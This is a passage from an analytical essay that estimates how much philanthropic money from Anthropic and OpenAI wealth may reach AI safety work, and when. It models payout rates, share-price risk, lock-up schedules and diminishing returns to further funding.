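The best-known estimate of yearly giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. On 19 May 2026 Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, predicted that AI wealth would add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend. She described her method as "napkin math". The lower figure rests on four assumptions:

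- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of a company worth $850 billion, so it has about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders own 13% of a company worth $900 billion and will give away 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees will have about $60 billion for charity, including the company's match. An earlier estimate was $20–40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion.
- All these donors will want to spend 10% of the money each year.

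The first three add up to $370 billion, and 10% of that is $37 billion. For the upper figure, Ransohoff assumed that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% a year. This gives $111 billion, which she rounded down to about $100 billion. Americans give roughly $600 billion a year to charity, so giving in her range would increase that total by 6% to 17%.

Her figures for Anthropic were somewhat high for the time. At May's share price of $58.90, the founders' pledge was worth $80 billion and the staff pledges and match about $47 billion. But she couldn't have known about the Public Benefit Fund, which would have added $50 billion, and Anthropic's shares have risen by almost half since then.

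Redoing her sum gives a much larger total. The Anthropic promises were worth $263 billion at the close on 23 November. At OpenAI's latest reported valuation, the foundation's stake would add up to $325 billion, for a total of up to $588 billion. Ten percent of that a year is $59 billion. More than half of the total still depends on private valuations, since OpenAI's listing was still only planned as of early September.

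Ransohoff's weakest assumption is that donors will spend 10% of their assets a year. She chose that rate because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. These averages come from institutions that already have staff and grantees, and usually assets they can sell. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $22 billion of her $37 billion a year, but its target is to invest at least $1 billion in a year. If it gave only that much and the Anthropic donors still spent 10%, the total would be $16 billion.

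Ransohoff describes the $37 billion as what donors would like to spend if they can find good uses for it. She lists several reasons it could be lower, including either company stumbling "a la FTX" or donors being more cautious. The figure has since been widely cited, often without these caveats.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, accepted the arithmetic but did not treat it as a forecast. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked him what would happen if both companies went public. Berger replied that spending at Ransohoff's rate would equal four or five Gates Foundations a year, but still less than 10% of American giving. Asked how large Coefficient might become, he said "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors will each decide separately.

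*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a reply to Ransohoff from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, is more sceptical. It recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, the billions in donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and expects AI money to change less than people think. Past disappointments are a good reason to doubt that the money will be given quickly, but less reason to doubt the amount of wealth, which in Anthropic's case a public market now prices every day.

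Neither the $250 billion nor the $37 billion a year is an estimate of AI safety funding. All the sums promised from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth are for other causes as well as AI safety. Anthropic's other recent promises suggest how widely the money could be spread. The company has pledged $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children.

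## How much of the promised money will reach AI safety, and when?

A middle estimate is that Anthropic's promises will add about $2.4 billion a year to AI safety funding from 2028, compared with the roughly $1.55 billion that all donors are committing in 2026. Little of this can arrive before spring 2027, because most of Anthropic's staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until then, and the founders must wait longer. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about $30 million a year under pessimistic assumptions to $21 billion under optimistic ones.

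### Will donors keep their promises?

Some of the promises are much easier to break than others. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, according to Canelakes. Anthropic could indefinitely delay gifts from its Public Benefit Fund. A staff member's gift is final once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, but the October match and the donations it matched came to only 37 to 56 million shares, less than 2% of the 3 billion promised.

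A founder can also keep the pledge in full without funding much work. Sataua notes that founders could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds. An average founder who put the whole $16 billion into a private foundation would have honoured the pledge, even if the foundation then distributed only the legal minimum of about $800 million a year.

The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Its nearly 260 members promise to give away at least half of their wealth. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies finding that the combined wealth of the original American members grew by 283% in 15 years. Much of their giving went to private foundations.

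This doesn't prove that they broke their promise, since they have a lifetime to keep it. The increase is about 9% a year, net of whatever they gave away. A donor who gives away 5% of their assets in a year will still get richer if the rest grow by 15%. The same could easily happen to Anthropic's founders.

A donor can also keep a general promise to give while dropping a particular cause. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb joined the Giving Pledge in 2025 with Seemay Chou. His Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund could not find that money. Observer lists scientific research and digital sentience among the areas the fund supports.

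People who study philanthropy expect Anthropic's donors to give, but perhaps not soon. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, because there is little else they could do with so much money. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of effective altruism, trusts the staff to keep most of their promises.

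Some of Anthropic's founders have been promising to give for a long time. Dario Amodei was a student in 2010 when he joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). At least 50 current and former employees have joined, including fellow founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. Amodei's early pledge is better evidence of his commitment to giving than one he made after becoming a billionaire. But 50 people is less than 1% of a staff of 5,300, and membership doesn't guarantee that a donor's money will arrive, since Sam Bankman-Fried was also a member.

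One forum commenter underestimated how much Anthropic's employees would give, guessing $250 million to $1 billion in total and reasoning that almost nobody donates half of their money. The company's October match alone was worth $2 billion, though much of that may still be in donor-advised funds. The generous match probably explains part of the error.

### When can they give?

Anthropic's share filing lists many dates on which shareholders may start to sell. The schedule below combines Canelakes's account with Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* and Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The share numbers are upper limits for staff and other shareholders combined, and they come from a prospectus issued before Anthropic enlarged the offering.

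| Date | What shareholders may do |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Staff may sell 10% of their shares. Up to 316 million shares become eligible for sale. |
| December 2026 to early February 2027 | Four more releases of about 300 to 350 million shares each |
| After the first results since the listing | Staff may sell another 35%. Up to 1.7 billion shares become eligible at once, and more follow in stages. |
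| By 17 May 2027 | The main restriction on staff ends, and founders may sell some shares. Up to 3 billion shares become eligible. |
| By 18 November 2027 | The restriction on founders ends. |

Mint reports that after the first two opportunities to sell, staff must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. An employee who decides on 17 May to sell shares and donate the proceeds might not have the cash until mid-July. The first full year in which staff and founders can all give freely is therefore 2028.

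Much of the staff's money will then go through donor-advised funds, which have no required payout. On average, these funds pay out 20% to 25% of their assets a year, according to the figures Ransohoff used. If a fund earned nothing, donors would pay out about two-thirds of it in five years at a rate of 20% a year, but less than a quarter at 5%.

The average payout rate is a weak predictor of what Anthropic's staff will do. It would still be 22.5% if half the accounts paid out 45% and the other half paid out nothing. A donor who adds $5,000 every December and gives it away by spring is also in a very different position from an engineer who has $9 million in a new account and doesn't know which charities to support.

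### Will short timelines make them hurry?

Many people at Anthropic expect AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, which gives them a reason to donate quickly, since a grant to make advanced AI safe does little good if it arrives after the danger. Soskis thinks the sense that AI is both dangerous and promising should make AI donors act more urgently than earlier generations did. Adam Nash, the head of Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, told KSL that people working in AI "are giving now". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also sees how his customers behave.

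However, the same beliefs can lead a donor to wait. If AI companies are about to become far more valuable, a share kept for two years could pay for several times as many grants. Transformer reported in March that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell their shares, partly because staff thought the company was worth more than its valuation.

The forum post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* takes this reasoning much further, estimating that about $7 billion, invested well now, could fund AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that giving starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while investments double every year. The amount that must be set aside today for each year's grants is therefore only 80% of the amount for the previous year's, so the total stays finite.

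The author would probably save most of the remaining money to buy computing power for safety work once AI can do much of the research itself, but thinks donors are currently spending too little. The author also thinks very aggressive investing could increase a donor's share of the world's wealth 400-fold by the time AI can do that, but calls the figure unstable. Commenters objected that borrowing to invest can wipe out a fortune, and that no fund could earn such returns on hundreds of billions of dollars. The case for waiting could still convince a donor who expects far lower returns.

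Advisers can help reduce delays when donors are too busy to choose where to give. Coefficient Giving now seeks outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. But some groups that Anthropic's staff might support won't take their money. Astralis refuses it, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it has turned down some donations to protect its impartiality.

Promises from new donors can increase giving before their money arrives. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". AI safety didn't benefit from this increase.

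### What if the share price falls?

Anthropic's share price could fall before donors sell. A 69% drop from the listing price would only return the shares to their February 2026 level, and would cut the value of the promises from $249 billion to $78 billion.

The end of the restrictions in spring 2027 could lower the share price. According to the prospectus, sales by existing shareholders, or the expectation of them, could have that effect. Employees who have to schedule a sale 60 days ahead also can't react quickly to bad news.

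The forum post therefore advises shareholders to sell most of their stake as soon as they can. It argues that AI safety donors already depend far too heavily on Anthropic, and that a donated dollar may do more good if the company fails, because fewer other donors will have money. If AI shares fell generally, existing funders might not be able to replace the lost donations.

The comparison with FTX is limited because Anthropic has a large and fast-growing business. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. FTX's grantees had no assurance that they could keep their grants, but Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

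Anthropic's revenue is real, but $1.5 trillion could still be the wrong price. It is about 46 times the company's annual revenue, estimated by doubling the half-year figure. The ratio was probably lower by November because revenue was growing quickly, but investors are still paying for years of further growth. If growth slows, the shares could lose most of their value even if Anthropic remains a large, honest business. A sensible charity would treat an FTX-style collapse as unlikely, but a large fall in the share price as a fairly ordinary risk.

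### Which causes will get the money?

The founders haven't named any recipients for most of their wealth. In the essay that set out the pledge, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", which suggests the money is meant for people who lose out economically as well as for AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund also focuses on workers, so it may give little to preventing catastrophes.

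Staff seem more interested in AI safety. Takvim reports that early employees hope to use their wealth to reduce existential risks from AI, and that some have invited charities to the company's San Francisco offices to help them decide where to give. Animal projects are also popular. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL he had connected with a couple of employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

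Global health will be a strong competitor for the promised money because it can use so much. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle was that recipients need mobile phones, so it has secured investment to supply many more, at about $15 each. A donor can see roughly what $1 billion would do there, but AI safety nonprofits would have to grow by almost two-thirds to spend an extra $1 billion a year.

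Donors who care about AI safety may prefer to fund political campaigns. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who support AI safety rules, according to Transformer. One AI safety researcher reported donating $129,000 to such campaigns in 2025, more than they earned that year. These donations might reduce the same risks, but the totals here exclude them.

The forum post gives rare numerical guesses about the split. Its author expects 17% of the founders' shares to pay for "good AI safety stuff" and staff to donate 14% of theirs well. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, and the author thinks staff have pledged 65%. So in both cases, about 21% of the pledged shares would fund work the author approves of. The author calls the estimates "quick guesses" and advises readers not to defer to them.

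The 21% figure already accounts for broken promises. If donors give 70% of what they promised, it implies that 30% of what they give goes to good AI safety work. The share going to all AI safety work would be higher, because the author excludes projects that seem useless. One commenter expects many such projects, and thinks Anthropic's donors will favour "basically, inoffensive safety research that's unlikely to actually prevent extinction".

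### Low, middle and high cases

A simple model multiplies the value of the promised shares by three percentages: the percentage that donors actually hand over, the percentage of that money that goes to AI safety, and the percentage paid out each year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the promised shares ($ billion) | 78 | 249 | 334 |
| Donors hand over | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| AI safety's share | 5% | 20% | 35% |
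| Paid out each year | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| AI safety funding per year ($ billion) | 0.03 | 2.4 | 21 |
| Compared with $1.55 billion in 2026 | 2% | 1.6 times | 14 times |

In the model's middle case, donors hand over $174 billion of the $249 billion promised, including $35 billion for AI safety. Paying out 7% of that $35 billion a year would provide $2.4 billion annually. The model covers only the Anthropic promises and doesn't account for existing funders cutting back in response.

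The three share values use the price in February 2026, the price at the listing and the price at the first trade. If every founder backed out and everyone else gave in full, 55% of the promised shares would still be given, so 40% follow-through is very pessimistic. The middle figure for the proportion going to AI safety starts from the 30% implied by the forum post and is lower because the Public Benefit Fund will probably spend most of its money on other things.

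The 2% payout rate is close to that of effective altruist donors in 2021, who gave about 1% of their committed wealth. A rate of 7% is typical of foundations, and 20% is the lower end of the average for donor-advised funds. The overall rate seems more likely to resemble that of foundations, because the founders and the Public Benefit Fund hold 73% of the promised shares.

The low and high cases are both unlikely, since they require every input to be low or every input to be high. The $2.4 billion would not arrive immediately. In 2027, only the staff promises, worth $66 billion with the company's match, are likely to matter much, and only for about half the year. If staff follow through on 70% of them, give 30% of that to AI safety and pay out at 7% a year, AI safety would get about $500 million in 2027. At 20% a year, it would get $1.4 billion, nearly as much as all donors are committing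 in 2026.

The forum post's author is more optimistic, expecting more than $100 billion in today's money for AI safety over time. The author includes outside investors, whom the model leaves out, but also seems to overestimate staff pledges. The author puts these at about 16% of the company, while the staff pledges and match described by Canelakes come to between 4% and 5%. Correcting this alone would reduce the AI safety money expected from Anthropic shares, at the listing valuation, from about $105 billion to $75 billion.

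The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Yearly funding with the low value ($ billion) | Yearly funding with the high value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Follow-through | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| AI safety's share | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Yearly payout | 0.7 | 7.0 |

Within these ranges, yearly funding depends most on the payout rate and least on whether donors keep their word, though the press focuses mostly on the latter. A founder who gives everything away over 40 years would do less for AI safety in 2028 than one who gives half as much within five years.

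Over a longer period, the choice of cause matters more relative to the speed of giving. If a donor pays out 2% of the remaining money each year and the rest earns nothing, 18% has gone to charities after ten years. At 20% a year, 89% has. The tenfold difference in yearly rates leads to only about a fivefold difference in the total paid out, while a donor who gives 35% to AI safety still provides seven times as much as one who gives 5%.

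## Does each further dollar buy less?

Each further dollar probably buys less, but how much less depends on whether the number of good projects grows as fast as the money. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to rise almost sixfold, from $168 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2026. The next dollar might do only 17% as much good as it did in 2024 if the supply of good projects has stayed the same, or just as much if the supply has also grown sixfold. Global health funders publish numbers that help test whether further dollars buy less, but no AI safety funder seems to.

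The argument for falling returns is that funders pay first for the projects they think best, so extra money goes to projects they ranked lower. Each further grant then does less good. Suppose five projects cost $1 million each and would do 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 units of good. With $2 million, funders pay for the best two, and the next grant would do 5 units. With $4 million, they pay for the best four, and the next grant would do only 2.

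But the list may grow along with the pool. If three more projects appear, worth 8, 6 and 4 units, the $4 million goes to the projects worth 10, 8, 7 and 6. The next grant then produces 5 units, as it did when the pool was half the size.

The argument also assumes that funders can tell good projects from bad ones. If they chose at random from a long list, the next grant would be worth about as much as the average one, however much they had already spent. AI safety grantmakers rarely learn whether a grant helped prevent a catastrophe, so their rankings are presumably rough. Rough rankings would make the value of each further grant fall more slowly, but only because some of the early money went to weak projects.

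### The case for logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed a rule for how fast returns fall. In a field with many different problems, he argued, the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the money spent:

total benefit = a × log(money spent) + a constant

Each doubling of the money then adds the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, which is *a* divided by the money already spent, so it halves when spending doubles.

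The theory behind the rule comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*. He assumes that a field's problems vary enormously in difficulty, with similar numbers at each level from easy to very hard. He also assumes that harder problems aren't generally more valuable to solve, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million. Solving each one does one unit of good on average. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten units cost $10 million, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Every tenfold increase in spending therefore buys about the same amount of progress.

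The rule holds approximately even if researchers don't work in that order. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve if researchers know everything and always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know nothing and work on all the problems at once, returns fall a little more slowly. One of his simulations has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising total spending from 200 units to 1,000 cuts marginal value to about a quarter of what it was, while the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth.

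Some evidence of diminishing returns comes from other fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt points to a similar pattern in American drug approvals, though he accepts that it may have other causes. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the number of discoveries or drugs is a poor guide to how much good each one does.

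The rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If benefits follow the same pattern, doubling the money in a new field reduces marginal value by about 30% rather than 50%. AI safety had two main organisations in 2014, so the square-root pattern may fit it better.

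AI safety may also violate the assumption that discoveries have similar value, because one reliable method for controlling advanced AI could matter more than everything else the field produces. Most of the actual returns would then come all at once. Cotton-Barratt thinks the *expected* returns on a single problem can still be roughly logarithmic if nobody knows how hard it is, meaning that each doubling of spending adds a similar amount to the chance of solving it.

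### Money per project

A formula can combine the effects of a larger pool and a longer list:

marginal value ∝ (F/N)^(−η)

F is yearly funding, N is the number of comparable projects, and η (eta) measures how fast returns fall as each project gets more money. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the formula compares marginal value at two dates but doesn't give its absolute size.

If funders divide F dollars evenly among N projects, the next dollar goes to a project that already has F/N. If F and N both double, each project's budget stays the same, so the next dollar does as much good as before. When η is 0, the value of the next dollar doesn't fall as budgets grow. When η is 1, doubling the money per project halves that value, as in Cotton-Barratt's rule. The square-root pattern gives an η of 0.5.

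Coefficient's rise from $168 million to $1 billion multiplies F by 5.95. With an η of 1 and no new projects, marginal value falls to 17% of its old level (1/5.95). If N triples, the money per project roughly doubles and marginal value falls to about half. If N grows sixfold, marginal value doesn't fall.

Few people have tried to estimate η for AI safety. One attempt is in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), which models how fast donors should spend money to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) turn out well. The model uses Cook's best guess that doubling research spending produces 1.23 times as much new research each year, which corresponds to an η of 0.7. His 90% range corresponds to an η between 0.4 and 0.9. For spending on influence over AI developers, his best guess corresponds to 0.8. Cook admits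 to thinking about some of his guesses for only five minutes.

For comparison, an Open Philanthropy employee once said the organisation's estimate for GiveWell's top charities was roughly 0.38, which means a 10% increase in spending would reduce marginal value by almost 4%.

| η | Where the value comes from | N unchanged | N triples | N grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logarithmic returns | 17% | 50% | 100% |
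| 0.8 | Cook and Corlouer, influence | 24% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.7 | Cook and Corlouer, research | 29% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Square-root returns in a new field | 41% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.38 | GiveWell's top charities | 51% | 77% | 100% |

The percentages compare the marginal value of funding at $1 billion with its value at $168 million. The choice of η matters a lot if the number of projects stays the same, but not at all if it grows as fast as funding. People who agree about diminishing returns can therefore still disagree about whether a grant is worth less than it was in 2024. To match the growth in funding, the number of projects would have needed to grow about 2.4-fold a year for two years.

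N covers only projects as good as the earlier ones, so a rise in applications doesn't show that N has risen. Applicants may simply have heard that more money is available. An existing organisation can also raise N by expanding. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI is more than 2.7 times as much a year as its previous support, and Coefficient expects Epoch to roughly triple its capacity. So the cost per unit of capacity doesn't seem to be rising much, although that doesn't show that Epoch's new work will be as valuable as its old work.

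Elsewhere, some of the extra money may go to higher prices. Coefficient encourages its grantees to plan for higher salaries so they can compete for talented staff. If a nonprofit pays the same researcher 50% more for the same job, F rises without any extra research. The higher salary is still worthwhile if the researcher would otherwise leave, but each dollar buys less of her time.

New money can still do good even if marginal value falls steeply. With an η of 1 and no new projects, the average dollar added as funding grows from $168 million to $1 billion would do about 36% as much good as an extra dollar did in 2024, and the last dollar added would do 17% as much. The 17% is the relevant figure for a donor giving $100,000 at the end of that growth, while the 36% is relevant to someone judging the whole expansion.

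The calculation probably exaggerates the fall because F should include all spending on similar work, not just Coefficient's. If companies, governments and other donors spent a steady $500 million a year on comparable projects, total funding would rise from $668 million to $1.5 billion, and marginal value would fall to 45% of its starting level rather than 17%. But other donors' spending is growing too, and companies' spending is hard to observe, so the exact size of the correction is unknown.

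### What happened to the bar in global health

GiveWell states its funding bar as a multiple of a fixed benchmark. A programme at 6x does an estimated six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. According to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell lowered the bar from 8x to 6x earlier that year because it expected more funding. It tries to set the bar so that it can fund everything it finds above it.

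Coefficient Giving uses different units, in which a health programme at 1,000x saves a year of healthy life for $100. In July 2026, it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* that it was lowering its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. It can now support programmes that cost twice as much for each year of healthy life.

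| Date | Coefficient's global health bar | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | Comparison with cash transfers to poor households |
| 2019 | about 1,000x | Estimate of what GiveWell's top charities could do with more money |
| 2023 | about 2,100x | Fewer assets, changed allocations and better opportunities |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | More assets and higher spending |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | Much more money expected from Good Ventures and others |

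The first two figures come from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The bar's tenfold rise in 2019 shows that better opportunities can raise the bar even when funding doesn't fall. By December 2025, Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% in two years, but the bar had fallen by only 5%. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes this partly to new programmes, such as one on lead poisoning, which added good grants as spending rose.

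The much larger drop in 2026 supports the argument for falling returns. Coefficient accepts that the next dollar given to GiveWell will do less good than in the past couple of years. However, the list of grants worth making can also grow substantially. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and expects to grant about $1 billion in 2026. It attributes only around $90 million of the 2026 grants, about 15% of the increase, to the lower bar.

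GiveWell credits much of the rest to a deliberate search for bigger grants and to the growth of its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years. The list of opportunities can also grow because conditions get worse. Some opportunities appeared because governments cut foreign aid, and about $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to needs those cuts had created.

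If the 6x bar holds at $1 billion, marginal value will have fallen by 25% while yearly grants grew 2.4-fold. An η of 0.33 with a fixed list and an η of 1 with a list that grew 1.8-fold would explain this equally well. The lower bar contributed little to GiveWell's growth, which suggests that the list did grow, so returns on a fixed list probably fall faster than an η of 0.33 implies.

The bars are rough estimates. In December 2025 Coefficient revised how it converts GiveWell's units into its own, which raised the estimated value of GiveWell's recommendations by 44% although the programmes hadn't changed. When researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of Coefficient's global health grants, their estimates differed by a factor of about three. A 25% change in a bar shows which way a funder is moving, but it is too small to prove much about the real value of a grant.

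AI safety returns could also fall faster than global health returns if the list of projects to fund doesn't grow. Coefficient thinks its own returns fall more steeply than GiveWell's, partly because GiveWell supports projects that are easier to expand. A vaccine programme can add another district, for example. Advocacy and scientific research are harder to expand, and AI safety consists mainly of research and policy work.

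### The missing AI safety bar

Coefficient's lower bar applies only to global health and wellbeing. A funder that wants to do as much good as possible tries to make its last dollar equally valuable in each area, which Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, calls "equalizing marginal philanthropic returns". If the last dollar did twice as much good in one area as in another, the funder could do more good by moving money to the first. But Oehlsen describes this approach within the global health portfolio, and outsiders can't use it to infer the bar for AI safety.

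Coefficient mentions a bar for its AI grants but has not published a number. It says it will keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. This shows that the bar is above zero, but we can't tell from it whether the bar has fallen since 2024.

The closest thing to a public funding bar for AI safety dates from the shortage after FTX collapsed. According to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Open Philanthropy decided that it had to become more selective because its main donors' Meta shares had fallen while the number of projects seeking money was growing. The formula would also predict a higher bar after these changes.

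Open Philanthropy set the new bar by sorting past grants, including grants from FTX's charities, into tiers. It worked out how much it could spend each year to use up the money in 20 to 50 years, then looked at which grants it could have afforded. Relying heavily on intuition, staff decided to fund everything in "tier 4" or above and some grants in "tier 5". Outsiders can't convert a tier into good done per dollar, and Coefficient hasn't published a series that would show whether today's grants would have passed.

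Other evidence is indirect and can't show how the bar for funding has changed. In its first round, grantmaking.ai funded 33 projects, although its reviewers had endorsed 91, so some reviewers still think good projects are going unfunded. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. A large grant might support an unusually good plan, or it might reflect a lower bar for the last few million dollars.

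### When another donor would have paid

The value of a gift also depends on whether somebody else would have funded the project. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a project that a large funder would otherwise have paid for with probability *p*. If the funder saves its money, it can spend it on the next grant on its list. The expected value of the donor's gift is:

value of the gift = p × m + (1 − p) × v

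Here *v* is the value of the chosen project and *m* is the value of the large funder's last grant, both for the same amount of money. The donor's gift is worth *v* if the funder would certainly have refused the project, and *m* if the funder would certainly have paid for it, because the gift then frees the funder's money for that last grant.

A larger pool can lead a funder to lower its bar. The funder then approves more proposals, which raises *p*, and its last grant does less good, which lowers *m*. The example below uses a project that does 10 units of good.

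| Case | p | m | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool | 30% | 5 | 8.5 |
| The last grant gets worse | 30% | 2 | 7.6 |
| The funder is likelier to pay | 80% | 5 | 6.0 |
| Both happen | 80% | 2 | 3.6 |

The gift loses more than half its value even though the project is just as good. The loss is largest for obvious choices, such as a well-known research group whose plans every large funder has read. *p* may still be near zero for a small project that the large funders haven't heard of, or for an organisation that refuses their money.

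If the marginal grant is about as good as the chosen project, displacement hardly matters, because the money does about as much good either way. It matters most when some projects are much better than the marginal grant. Coefficient Giving rates some grants at two to five times Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. With a *p* of 50%, a gift to one of these would be worth 1.5 to 3 times the marginal grant, and a lower *p* would bring its value closer to two to five times.

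Coefficient's support for GiveWell is an example of displacement. GiveWell expected to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024 but raised $307 million. Coefficient says the shortfall left stronger opportunities unfunded, and it gave this as a minor reason for supporting GiveWell more generously in 2026. By the same logic, Coefficient would probably have given somewhat less if the other donors had given more.

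In AI safety, the funder may not spend a displaced dollar straight away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, claims that most of the new capital is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. If a funder lacks staff rather than money, it may save the dollar, and *m* becomes the value of a grant made years later. That value could be lower still if a lot of new money arrives first.

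A gift can also attract an equal amount from another funder, as with the policy groups that limit their reliance on Good Ventures. In the formula, *p* is then −1, because the other funder gives more instead of less. A gift to a project with a value of 10 is worth 20 minus *m*, the value of the last grant, because the extra dollar comes from elsewhere in the other funder's budget. In the example, *m* falls from 5 to 2, so the gift's value rises from 15 to 18. A larger pool makes this kind of gift more valuable, because the money it attracts would otherwise have gone to a less valuable grant.

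### Could returns rise instead?

Some work achieves almost nothing below a minimum scale. Two million dollars could not have brought a COVID vaccine to billions of people, so the second million would have been nearly as useless as the first. An AI experiment may also need a large computing budget to produce a useful result. A grant that pays for the second half of that budget could be excellent, even though the first half could have been wasted on its own.

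As the pool of funding grows, funders can consider projects that were previously too large, and the best of these may be better than anything they could fund before. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, may partly reflect this. Coefficient says it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. A pool of $80 million a year, roughly what the three main funders gave in 2023, could not have supported many projects of that size.

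Cook and Corlouer's model has a version of this effect. They assume that the chance of making AGI safe follows an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation barely helps at first, then helps a lot, and eventually makes little difference again. They also tested how the result changes with the amount of money available. The next table converts part of that test into gains per dollar, using their baseline of $4 billion. The score is their discounted probability of success.

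| Money available ($ billion) | Success score | Gain per added $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.092 | – |
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.386 | 0.035 |
| 40 | 0.668 | 0.008 |

The gain per dollar falls throughout, despite the S-shaped curve, probably because diminishing returns to spending outweigh the benefit of reaching the steep part. The figures cover wealth that donors spend over many years, not a yearly budget, and they depend on Cook's quick guesses. Still, returns for the field as a whole don't necessarily rise just because some projects need a minimum scale. Funders can add many projects of different sizes, which smooths out the jumps.

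The larger uncertainty is that safety work in 2026 may not have the same value as safety work in 2024. The formula can include this as a multiplier, A:

marginal value ∝ A × (F/N)^(−η)

If the money per project has doubled and η is 1, the marginal value of a dollar falls by half. But if the same work has become twice as valuable because powerful AI is closer, A doubles and cancels the loss. Coefficient thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and gives this as a reason for spending more. The growth of AI companies also creates much of the new wealth, so the pool of funding is likely to be largest when the work is most urgent.

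A can fall too. Safety research may become useless if developers start building AI in a different way. Cook and Corlouer guess that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Companies or universities might also solve a problem first, which would make donor-funded work on it redundant. Cook and Corlouer consider their model's poor treatment of outside research its biggest weakness.

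AI could also change how much research a dollar buys. If AI assistants can run experiments that once needed scarce specialists, donors could fund more research by buying computing power. More projects would become feasible, and returns would fall more slowly. But cheaper research would also help companies build more capable AI, which could leave less time to use the results of safety research. Cook and Corlouer expected these effects not to change their overall results much, but they wrote in 2022 and held the rate of diminishing returns constant over time.

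## Is the shortage money, or people who can spend it well?

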